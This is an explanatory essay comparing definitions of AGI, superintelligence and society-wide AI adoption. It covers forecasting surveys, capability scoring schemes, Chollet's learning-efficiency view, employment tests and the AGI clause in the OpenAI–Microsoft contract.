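# Definitions of fully developed AI: AGI, superintelligence and AI throughout society as rival endpoints

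## What a forecast of advanced AI has to specify

Forecasters of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) predict different events. Some estimate the year when a machine will first be able to do most of the mental tasks people do, others the year when machines will far outperform people at those tasks, and others the year when AI will be used throughout the economy. "Fully developed AI" is an everyday phrase with no agreed technical meaning, and it can refer to any of these.

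Two forecasts can therefore seem to contradict each other and both come true. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both can be right because the researcher is dating the first appearance of an ability, while the economist is dating a change in the labour market. But human-level machines would then have to exist for at least fifteen years without a major effect on jobs. Anyone who expects AGI to take over most office work within a year or two of its arrival has to reject one of the forecasts. Even with the definitions clear, people can still disagree about how long AGI would take to affect employment.

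### Narrow AI, AGI, superintelligence and ubiquitous integration

Narrow AI does one task or one family of tasks, such as playing chess or recognising images, and may do it far better than any person. AGI commonly means a hypothetical system that would match or exceed humans across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, according to METR's *AGI*, a short overview from an organisation that measures AI abilities. Definitions differ on which humans and tasks to use for comparison and how well the system must perform. Superintelligence greatly exceeds the best humans at practically all mental tasks, but some writers set a higher bar. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, reserves the word for systems that outperform the combined expertise of humanity.

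Breadth and level of ability can vary separately, so these endpoints do not lie on a single scale. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser (2026) points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call superintelligence. When one of those people gives a date for "AGI", it is a date for superintelligence in his sense.

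Ubiquitous integration, the remaining endpoint, is the state in which AI is routinely used throughout the economy, government and daily life, whatever its level of ability. It may not require AGI. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, wrote in a post quoted by the American Enterprise Institute in April 2025 that even if development stopped at the level of that spring's models, a decade of major change in medicine, law, education and programming would follow as people worked out how to use them.

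### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues sort forecasts by the stage they predict. A capability exists once some system has it, most likely inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when the capability is part of widely used products or working routines. Transformation begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states become measurable at a significant scale.

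*Keep the Future Human* describes a hypothetical AGI working in a major research hospital. It would read each incoming patient's data, follow new medical literature, propose diagnoses and treatments, run clinical trials and draw up the staff rota, all at least as well as the hospital's best specialists.

- At the capability stage the company has tried the system on old case records and found its treatment plans as good as the specialists'. No patient has met it. Even this much may be hard to establish, since, as Sarma and colleagues note, test scores can demonstrate narrow skills while broad real-world ability may resist checking in a laboratory.
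- At deployment, hospitals have bought the system and doctors consult it every morning. The hospitals still employ about as many people as before, and the waiting lists are about as long.
- At transformation the national figures move: what a course of treatment costs, how many radiologists have work, how long patients live.

The headline "AI doctors by 2032" could refer to any of these, and a long time could pass between them. A company may hold back a finished system for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adds physical limits, such as infrastructure and supply chains, that AGI would not immediately remove. By that reasoning, projections for 2030 could stay reasonably reliable even if AGI arrived in 2027. The usual precedent is the slow electrification of factories, though software spreads faster than wiring and a sufficiently capable system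 might help deploy itself.

Computer scientists typically forecast capability and economists forecast transformation, which is why the 2030 and 2045 dates differ. Which stage matters depends on the decision. A government worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks has to watch capability, because a dangerous ability can do harm before it is widely used. A ministry planning retraining schemes can track changes in the labour market instead.

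The stages follow one another for any given capability, but AI could still transform society before AGI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting. On a scale that ranks technologies by their impact on society, the experts gave an average 70% chance that AI would rank at least as high as electricity by 2040, with 35% for electricity's own level and 35% for the two levels above it combined. The same experts' median date for AGI was 2050, assuming AGI comes this century. Taken together, then, they expect very large effects from systems that fall short of AGI, at least under the survey's demanding definition.

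### The choices inside a definition

That definition is a useful specimen because it spells out so much. The institute asked about a commercially available AI system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at a running cost of no more than five times that of the equivalent human labour. The standard is how professionals performed in 2025, so the bar does not rise as workers themselves get better with AI's help. Shorter definitions make the same choices silently, or leave them to the reader:

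- Which human must the machine match? The institute chose a professional who outdoes nine in ten of her colleagues. Keep the Future Human asks "full" AGI to equal the top experts at essentially everything, and concedes that no human being meets that standard. People differ so much at any mental task that there is no single "human level" to fall back on.
- What share of the tasks? OpenAI's charter of 2018 speaks of systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Both 51% and 99% are "most". The institute's 90% applies to each occupation separately, so a system that was brilliant at law and hopeless at accountancy would fail.
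- Does physical work count? METR leaves it out of its own working definition. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, includes it in its question on the first general AI system, which must be able to put together a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari when someone gives it suitable robotic hardware and instructions.
- How reliable must the machine be? The Metaculus question calls for a system that can "reliably" pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges try to unmask it, and then accepts a single well-designed demonstration as proof. A hospital buying diagnostic software would want rather more than one good afternoon.
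- At what cost? A system that drafted flawless contracts at a hundred times a lawyer's fee would prove that the capability exists. It would fail the institute's test, and few law firms would have reason to buy it.
- Is the question feasibility or adoption? The institute's system has to be on sale, but no employer need have bought it. Definitions by economic effect do need customers: METR lists versions that equate AGI with $100 billion in profits or with 10% growth in world output.
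- One system or many? Metaculus asks for a single unified system. A programming model, a diagnosis program and a robot controller from different firms might cover the required abilities between them and still not count.
- Who judges? For the institute it is a majority of its own panel, for Metaculus the platform's administrators. Often it is nobody. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, each said that AGI was here; neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

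Even careful writers define AGI inconsistently. A footnote to the institute's article restates its definition as a commercial system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This raises the human benchmark from the 90th percentile to the best, but drops the cost limit and the requirement to succeed in every occupation, so it is unclear which version would be achieved first.

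The RAND review similarly gives two very different definitions of "high-level machine intelligence", a term from surveys of AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues define it in one chapter as carrying out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and in their summary as outperforming humans at every task. They disclose that language models drafted most of the text, which people then revised and checked, so the review is a better guide to how forecasts fit together than to the wording of any one survey, which is best checked in the survey itself.

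### Reading the date

A forecast has to define its date as well as its event. A median can be the year by which a single forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, or the middle answer from a group. Surveys often combine the two by asking each respondent for the year by which the event has a 50% chance of happening, then publishing the middle answer. "Experts predict AGI in 2050" is a poor summary of either kind of median. A forecaster whose median is 2050 thinks there is an even chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year.

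The median can also be far from the mode, the year that a forecaster thinks most likely. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and their abilities then increase very fast. Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors say in a footnote that the scenario depicts roughly their mode and that their median date for AGI is somewhat later. When the most likely years are soon but long delays are also possible, those delays make the median later without changing the mode. Readers who take the year in the title as the group's median will overestimate its confidence in an early date.

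Some date ranges commit a forecaster to more than others. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (RAND, 2025), a report written with the Centre for Future Generations, gives a "plausible window" for AGI between 2030 and 2040, or potentially earlier. It explicitly defines AGI as systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. But "plausible" doesn't specify a probability, so AGI arriving in 2045 would not clearly prove the forecast wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave quartiles, which are more specific. Assuming that AGI comes before 2100, the median expert gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, which puts half of the probability between those years.

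A spread of forecasts may also reflect each person's own uncertainty or disagreement between people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all its questions, roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. Because the panellists answered the same written questions, their disagreement is hard to attribute mainly to rival definitions. Sarma and colleagues similarly find that, in the field at large, people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

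Then there is the assumption that AGI comes at all. The Forecasting Research Institute asked first for the probability that AGI would arrive before 2100, and then for the year if it did. The median expert answered 80% to the first question and 2050 to the second. To get the overall chance of AGI by a given year, multiply the conditional chance by 0.8:

| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
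|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 or 2058 on a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures. The headline date of 2050 is therefore seven or eight years earlier than the date when these numbers imply a 50% chance of AGI, and it omits the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. This calculation is rough because the 80% and the dates are separate medians, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the others.

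The panellists were forecasting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. That agreement could come before a qualifying system goes on sale or some years after.

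## AGI defined by the range of human mental abilities

On the oldest view of AGI, a machine qualifies when its mental abilities range about as widely as a person's. It does not have to be on sale or to have changed anyone's job.

### The origin of the term

Mark Gubrud was the first to write of "artificial general intelligence", in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and perform almost any operation that otherwise needs human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, coined the same phrase in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Legg suggested it for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence*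 (2007) described systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve complex problems in many settings and learn to solve problems they knew nothing about when they were created. This definition separates AGI from narrow AI but doesn't specify how capable a system must be.

In the same year, Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a more exact account, in which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The mathematical version adds up the agent's scores in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. Each extra bit in the shortest program that generates an environment halves that environment's weight. Nobody can calculate the sum, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program, but it still defines a scale on which humans have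 no special place. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, still uses this picture. It treats human-level AGI as one point on a continuum that ends in "Universal AI", a theoretical ideal.

### Why stop at the human point?

One reason for defining AGI by human abilities is practical, though the choice can look arbitrary because a continuum has no obvious place to stop. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Psychologists have spent more than a century building tests that distinguish one human ability from another, and no such tests exist for minds in general.

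The more important reason is that a single weakness can keep a system dependent on people. Real work mixes abilities, and Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in even one of the main human faculties to fail at some tasks that most people manage. Suppose the hospital system described earlier diagnoses better than any specialist but cannot tell when a case is beyond its ability. A doctor then has to check every diagnosis, because nothing identifies the wrong ones. A person has to stay involved until the last gap of this kind closes. If that is right, the final step to the full human range changes more than any earlier step of the same size, and a forecaster has good reason to predict the date of that step.

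The range of a machine's mental abilities also depends only on the machine itself. A regulator can keep a capable system out of hospitals for ten years without making it any less capable. Some abilities that people count as intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear market price. A product can also make large profits without being generally intelligent, as Hendrycks and colleagues remark of the iPhone, which has earned billions.

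### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), a Google DeepMind team that included Legg, turned the idea into a grid. They drew six principles from nine earlier definitions, which ranged from Alan Turing's conversation test to the claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGIs. First, a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, which makes consciousness irrelevant. Second, it should cover both performance and generality. Third, it should focus on mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help; physical skills add to a system's generality but aren't essential. Fourth, a system needs only the potential to do a task and doesn't have to be deployed. Fifth, test tasks should resemble things that people value in real life. Sixth, the definition should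 include stages on the way to AGI as well as the endpoint.

The grid has two columns, for narrow and general systems, and a row for each level of performance. This is the general column above level 0 ("No AI"), with the older definitions that Morris and colleagues match to each level:

| Level | Performance on most mental tasks | Older definitions that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who held that 2023 chatbots qualify |
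| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg's, and many others |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | |
| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | OpenAI's charter |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | |

"AGI" could refer to level 1, 2 or 4, so whether a system from 2023 counts depends on which level is meant. Morris and colleagues put the leading language models of September 2023 at level 1, "emerging". The models wrote short essays and simple code at a competent level, but were still at the emerging level for most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. A system must perform at a given level on most tasks to earn that rating, so a few brilliant results do not raise it.

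The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate people and its code with that of programmers. A Competent AGI has to match the median translator at translating, the median accountant at accounting, and so on through most mental work. Morris and colleagues think this level best fits the usual idea of AGI. It already requires a wider range of skills than any one person has, though the system may be no better than the median skilled adult at each task.

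Autonomy has a separate scale, which runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. The same AI system in a hospital could polish a doctor's letters as a tool or run a ward as an agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels feasible, but people still decide which one to use. A forecast that AI agents will run hospitals by 2035 is therefore partly a forecast of those decisions, which a predicted date for AGI in this sense does not cover.

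The grid is more useful for sorting definitions than for deciding whether a system meets one. Morris and colleagues say that a clear verdict would require a standard set of test tasks, which they do not supply. The word "most" also allows a system to fail a large minority of tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, records an objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) that the grid classes systems only as narrow or general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, they propose five degrees of generality based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

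### Ten abilities and a score

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a definition of AGI that gives a numerical score. They define AGI as AI with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests. The theory rests on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test results rise and fall together across many people. Someone who does well on one memory test usually does well on others, so psychologists infer a shared ability behind them. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and more than eighty narrow abilities at the bottom. A standard list has sixteen broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical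 or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, that Hendrycks and colleagues exclude. They arrange the rest into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score.

For every narrow ability, the paper describes a type of task and gives examples, rather than setting a fixed exam. Anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. A grader checking common sense might ask what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. To check memory storage, the grader tells the system something one day and asks about it the next. AI companies sometimes train on material close to well-known tests, so graders should also try rewording the questions. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two careful graders may reach different totals.

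Their own grading of two OpenAI models came out like this, in points out of ten:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
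| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

A third of GPT-5's thirty-point gain over GPT-4 came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. GPT-5 earned four points for transcribing speech, the same as its combined score for deduction and working out what other people believe. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% unlikely within a year. Their project website lists only these two models and no 2026 system. The 57% describes a model that is more than a year old, so it is a poor measure of the distance that remains. Later work suggests that the unevenness has persisted. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (August 2026) attributes it to training data, arguing that progress is quick where data and tests are plentiful and stalls on brain functions that are hard to infer from behaviour. The paper proposes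 a cause rather than reporting new scores, but if this explanation is right, more of the same data will not fill the gaps.

Human tests may also fail to carry over to machines. *AI Evaluation* (2014), a survey that made an early case for measuring abilities rather than performance on single tasks, defines an ability as whatever lets an individual perform well across a range of tasks. In people, a short test can represent the whole range because psychologists have checked that the results correlate, but the same correlation cannot be assumed in a language model. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some parts of human cognition will not matter for artificial systems and that these systems will have processes that people lack.

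Their list of ten faculties is also different. It does not include mathematics, and they measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware. It does include attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), none of which Hendrycks and colleagues list separately. Although both groups started from research on human minds and listed ten items, a system could improve a good deal on one list while hardly improving on the other.

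The score also doesn't measure initiative, though an adult with the same test scores would notice what needed doing without being asked. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, observes that Hendrycks and colleagues never say whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted.

### Is 90% of the abilities 90% of an AGI?

A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory storage would score 90%, since each of the ten abilities is worth 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about a case like this, saying that such a system would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

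In a single conversation the system might seem like a complete AGI, but over a month in the hospital it would be much less than 90% of one. Each morning it would have forgotten the patients it had already met, and if a consultant corrected its reading of a scan on Monday, it could make the same mistake on Tuesday. The percentage is also a misleading guide to timing, because if continual learning is the hardest of the ten problems, the last 10% could take longer than the first 90%.

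A system that lacks long-term memory could keep notes instead, and developers already do something similar by feeding long records back into the model or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that the long records are expensive and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and judge it only by what it can accomplish. The disagreement matters less as the notes get better, because a system that used them to remember everything a person would, at a tolerable cost, ought to pass the memory questions under either approach.

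Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the averaging itself, because it lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. Fourati uses a family of averages that a single number, p, makes more or less forgiving. At p = 1 the result is the ordinary average. At p = 0 it is the geometric mean: multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still, and as p falls further the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. The proposed summary measure is the average result over all values of p from −1 to 1. Applying the same formulas to the imaginary amnesiac gives the first column of figures here:

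| Way of averaging | Nine abilities at 100%, one at 0% | GPT-5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 58% | 27% |
| Geometric | 25% | 16% | 0% |
| Harmonic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's summary measure | 38% | 24% | 7% |

(Fourati has 58% for GPT-5 where the current version of *A Definition of AGI* has 57%.)

A single zero would make the whole geometric score zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth of full marks. With a floor of one hundredth, the amnesiac would score 63% instead of 25%. Nobody has measured whether a model's memory is a hundredth or a millionth of a person's, so the 25% depends as much on the choice of floor as on the machine's abilities. Fourati also notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, since percentages on unrelated scales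 can be close by chance.

The correction is in the right direction, even if the exact numbers are not sound. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that improves only in memory storage, from 0% to 30%. The ordinary average rises by three points, while the geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. A forecaster who extends a trend line will get very different dates from the two measures. On the geometric mean, which is stricter, progress may look negligible until an improvement in one weak ability makes it look sudden.

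Other proposals set a minimum for each ability instead of averaging, so a system with amnesia fails however well it scores elsewhere. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) compares a system's worst result in each family of abilities with a threshold for that family. Burnell and colleagues profile a system by the percentage of people it outperforms on each of ten faculties. They treat a score above the human median on all ten as a sign that the system can match at least half of their human sample.

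Most people would also fail a test that required above-median scores on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would pass. They are correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, and normally distributed scores, only one in eleven would pass. A strict minimum can also exclude someone whose general intelligence nobody would deny. A person who is both blind and deaf would score zero on two of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list. Fourati holds that a system with no perception cannot be general, but the mathematics does not establish which gaps are disqualifying. That requires a separate argument about what each ability is needed for, which is much stronger for memory than for musical judgment.

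The weights are also a matter of choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues concede. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives half the total to sensorimotor ability, on the grounds that human thought depends on having a body. A system with no body but perfect scores in everything else would get 50% under this scheme, and could get 100% under the one Hendrycks and colleagues use.

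### Chollet's alternative: how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains relative to the knowledge it started with and the experience it has had. He thinks collections of skills are the wrong thing to measure. If two programs play a new board game equally well, but one needed ten million practice games and the other needed twenty, the second is far more intelligent by his definition, unless its programmers had built in the winning strategy. The definition also takes account of how wide a range of tasks the system can learn and how different they are from anything it has encountered before.

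Chollet rejects lists of tasks because developers can get a high score on any list they know in advance by collecting enough examples or writing enough rules to cover it. The resulting system may be useless on a task outside the list. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, quotes him as separating intelligence, "which is a process", from skill, which is its output. Morris and colleagues found a similar problem with five tests by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which include following a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Passing all five would not clearly show that a system is an AGI, although failing some of them may show that it is not.

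*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test built on Chollet's idea. The test has since become part of the dispute over whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an AGI. An AI enters an environment it has never seen, and its score depends on how many moves it needs to solve it, compared with a human baseline. It beats the test when its efficiency, averaged across all the private environments, is at least the human level. Counting moves allows a comparison between a person and a program, but it leaves out time and computing power, so a system could think for hours on expensive hardware between moves and still look efficient. Differences in the resources used can be large. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

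Learning has a smaller place in the other definitions. Morris and colleagues make the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality. Burnell and colleagues count learning as one of ten faculties, and Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC puzzles within on-the-spot reasoning, which makes up 10% of their score. A system can be skilled without being quick to learn, or the reverse. A model trained on nearly all written medicine may be superb at known diseases and slow to learn about a new one. Its patients will mostly care about its skill, since most of them have known diseases, but in the first weeks of an epidemic they would care about how fast it learns. For anyone who dates AGI from the arrival of a mind that can cope with whatever comes up, the lists undervalue the learning that Chollet emphasizes, though efficiency on small puzzles is weak evidence of other human abilities.

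### "Human level" has no fixed reference point

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level" intelligence does not define anything on its own. People differ too much in upbringing, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks, way of combining the results, or limit on time or computing power. Majumdar defines generality mathematically as a system's average performance over tasks drawn from a stated distribution, within a stated budget. The same system may therefore stop being an AGI if the mix of tasks changes.

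He also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the mix can have this effect. How alarming that is depends on what "small" means. If only 1% of the tasks change, an average score on a scale from 0 to 1 can shift by at most 0.01, so only a system that had barely passed will fail. If every task changes slightly, as when someone rewords all the questions, performance could collapse, and this is a realistic worry. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from the common experience that a model answers one prompt correctly and then confidently gives a wrong answer to a very similar one.

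A definition can meet this objection by doing what Majumdar asks and specifying the humans, the tests and the conditions. Burnell and colleagues specify a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who take the same tests as the machine, with the same instructions and access to the same tools. "Above the median of that sample on these tasks" is a definite claim that can turn out false. The objection therefore applies to loose talk of human-level AI, but not to a definition that names its humans and its tests. The choice of humans is still open. Morris and colleagues compare a system with skilled practitioners of each task, Hendrycks and colleagues with one well-educated adult, and Burnell and colleagues with a cross-section of adults who finished school. A machine could meet Burnell and colleagues' standard years before it meets the one set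 by Morris and colleagues.

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, raises a different objection, that human intelligence is itself specialised, so a machine that matched it would not be general. Majumdar similarly notes that people fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines, and do well at things like everyday conversation because they have adapted to a particular environment. Human intelligence is indeed specialised if "general" means good at every possible task, but no agent with finite resources could be general in that sense. In the ordinary sense, generality is a matter of degree, and people are remarkably general, since they can learn calculus and fly aircraft, which their ancestors never had to do.

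LeCun's objection is stronger against the idea that AI development ends at human breadth. If people have only some of the possible mental abilities, a machine could match all of ours and then develop others, so it would be premature to call it "fully developed" as soon as it matched us.

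## AGI defined by the work it can do

Another way to define AGI is by the work a machine can do rather than by its mental abilities. An employer looking for a bookkeeper checks whether the books balance, without testing her working memory, and he could judge a program the same way.

Defining AGI by the work it can do has much in its favor. People outside the laboratory can inspect the results of work, and work has a price. Wages show how much employers will pay for one kind of work over another, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had to choose their own weights. Work is also where many people will feel the effects of AI. A radiologist's income depends on whether a hospital can rely on software to read scans, not on whether the software remembers last week's patients or looks them up in a file, so the argument about memory and workarounds loses most of its importance.

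Defining AGI by the work it can do partly answers Chollet's complaint that developers can prepare for any list of tasks they know in advance. A system prepared for every paid task in the economy could do all of that work, even if its developer had learned little about intelligence.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an early version of this definition in 2005. He wanted to replace Turing's conversation test with an "employment test". To pass, he wrote in a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". He suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do.

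Nilsson includes physical work. The sample occupations on his lecture slides include housekeeping cleaners as well as receptionists, financial examiners and computer programmers, so a language model without a robot body could not do all of these jobs, however well it wrote.

*What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, calls the employment test more demanding than two other practical tests. In one, a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar house. In the other, which Ben Goertzel proposed, it must enrol at a university, take classes as students do and earn a degree. The ranking seems right, since a degree shows that someone has learned one subject, and no graduate can do every job.

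Nilsson's test does not require a single machine to do every job. He wrote of "programs", and a thousand narrow programs, each trained for one occupation, could together score highly. The test therefore measures how much human work machines can do, which a labour ministry would want to know, but not whether any of those machines is general.

### The wording of OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the most influential work-based definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Most of the definition's key terms are ambiguous.

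"Highly autonomous" seems to exclude a system that does excellent work only when someone prompts it at every step. Other writers who borrow the definition often leave out this requirement. Sarma and colleagues describe their definition as similar to the Charter's, but they emphasise measurable task performance over the autonomous pursuit of goals.

The word "outperform" in OpenAI's Charter requires a machine to be better than people but does not specify which people. Morris and colleagues matched this standard to the 99th percentile of skilled adults, a figure that does not appear in the Charter. Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition as doing most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. That version includes machines that only equal humans, and it adds the word "cognitive", which excludes physical work that OpenAI's definition allows.

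"Most" needs a unit. Consider an imaginary hospital whose staff do a hundred distinct tasks:

| Kind of work | Distinct tasks | Share of hours | Hourly pay | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | 60 | 25% | $24 | 16% |
| Specialist judgment | 25 | 20% | $100 | 54% |
| Hands-on care | 15 | 55% | $20 | 30% |

Software that outperformed the hospital's staff at all the paperwork, and at nothing else, would do most of the hospital's work measured by tasks, but only a quarter measured by hours and a sixth measured by wages. Software with superb specialist judgment would do most of the work only when measured by wages, and a nursing robot only when measured by hours. If the definition excludes hands-on care, the paperwork software also does most of the work by hours, because paperwork accounts for 25 of the remaining 45 percentage points of hours.

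Wages are the most natural reading of "economically valuable", but wages change, so a definition based on them also depends on when they are measured. Suppose the specialist software goes on sale and the price of an hour of specialist judgment falls from $100 to $5. The software's share of the hospital's work by value falls from 54% at the old prices to about 6% at the new ones, although it is as capable as before. A definition that uses current prices could therefore disqualify a machine because its own success had lowered the price of the work it does. Using the prices of a fixed year avoids this, but the Charter does not specify one.

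Defining AGI by economically valuable work may exclude unpaid work. A dinner cooked by a restaurant cook counts as economically valuable, but the same dinner cooked by a parent may not, depending on whether "valuable" means what people pay for or what they would pay for. A definition that excludes unpaid care leaves out a large amount of the work people do.

A forecaster can settle all of this in a paragraph by specifying a unit, a base year and a human to compare against. The Charter states a company's mission, and its wording may be precise enough for that, but the wording became a problem when a contract depended on it.

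### The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would raise money by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", but not AGI itself. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI.

The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter uses nearly the same words but refers to "systems" rather than "a system". A collection of specialised programs might therefore satisfy the Charter together, whereas the contract, read literally,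 requires a single system to outperform humans at most of this work.

As Willison remarks, a deal that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs a more concrete definition. The parties appear to have chosen one based on profit. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

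The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents the $100 billion profit condition as an addition to the older one, so the systems would also have to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. The systems needed only the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI could in principle have met the profit condition before earning the money, if someone accepted its business forecast. Many people have since summarised the definition as "AGI means $100 billion in profit", which omits both points.

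The $100 billion figure was based on what the investors were due, not on how capable a machine would have to be. If they had negotiated a lower maximum, the same machine would have met the condition sooner. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft hoped to make a similar sum, $92 billion, from investments of about $13 billion, according to early 2023 planning documents that came out in court.

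Until October 2025, according to Fortune, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely. The agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced that month added a check. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. The panel's verdict would have had these consequences:

- The agreement under which OpenAI shared revenue with Microsoft would end.
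- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would in any case run out in 2030.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.

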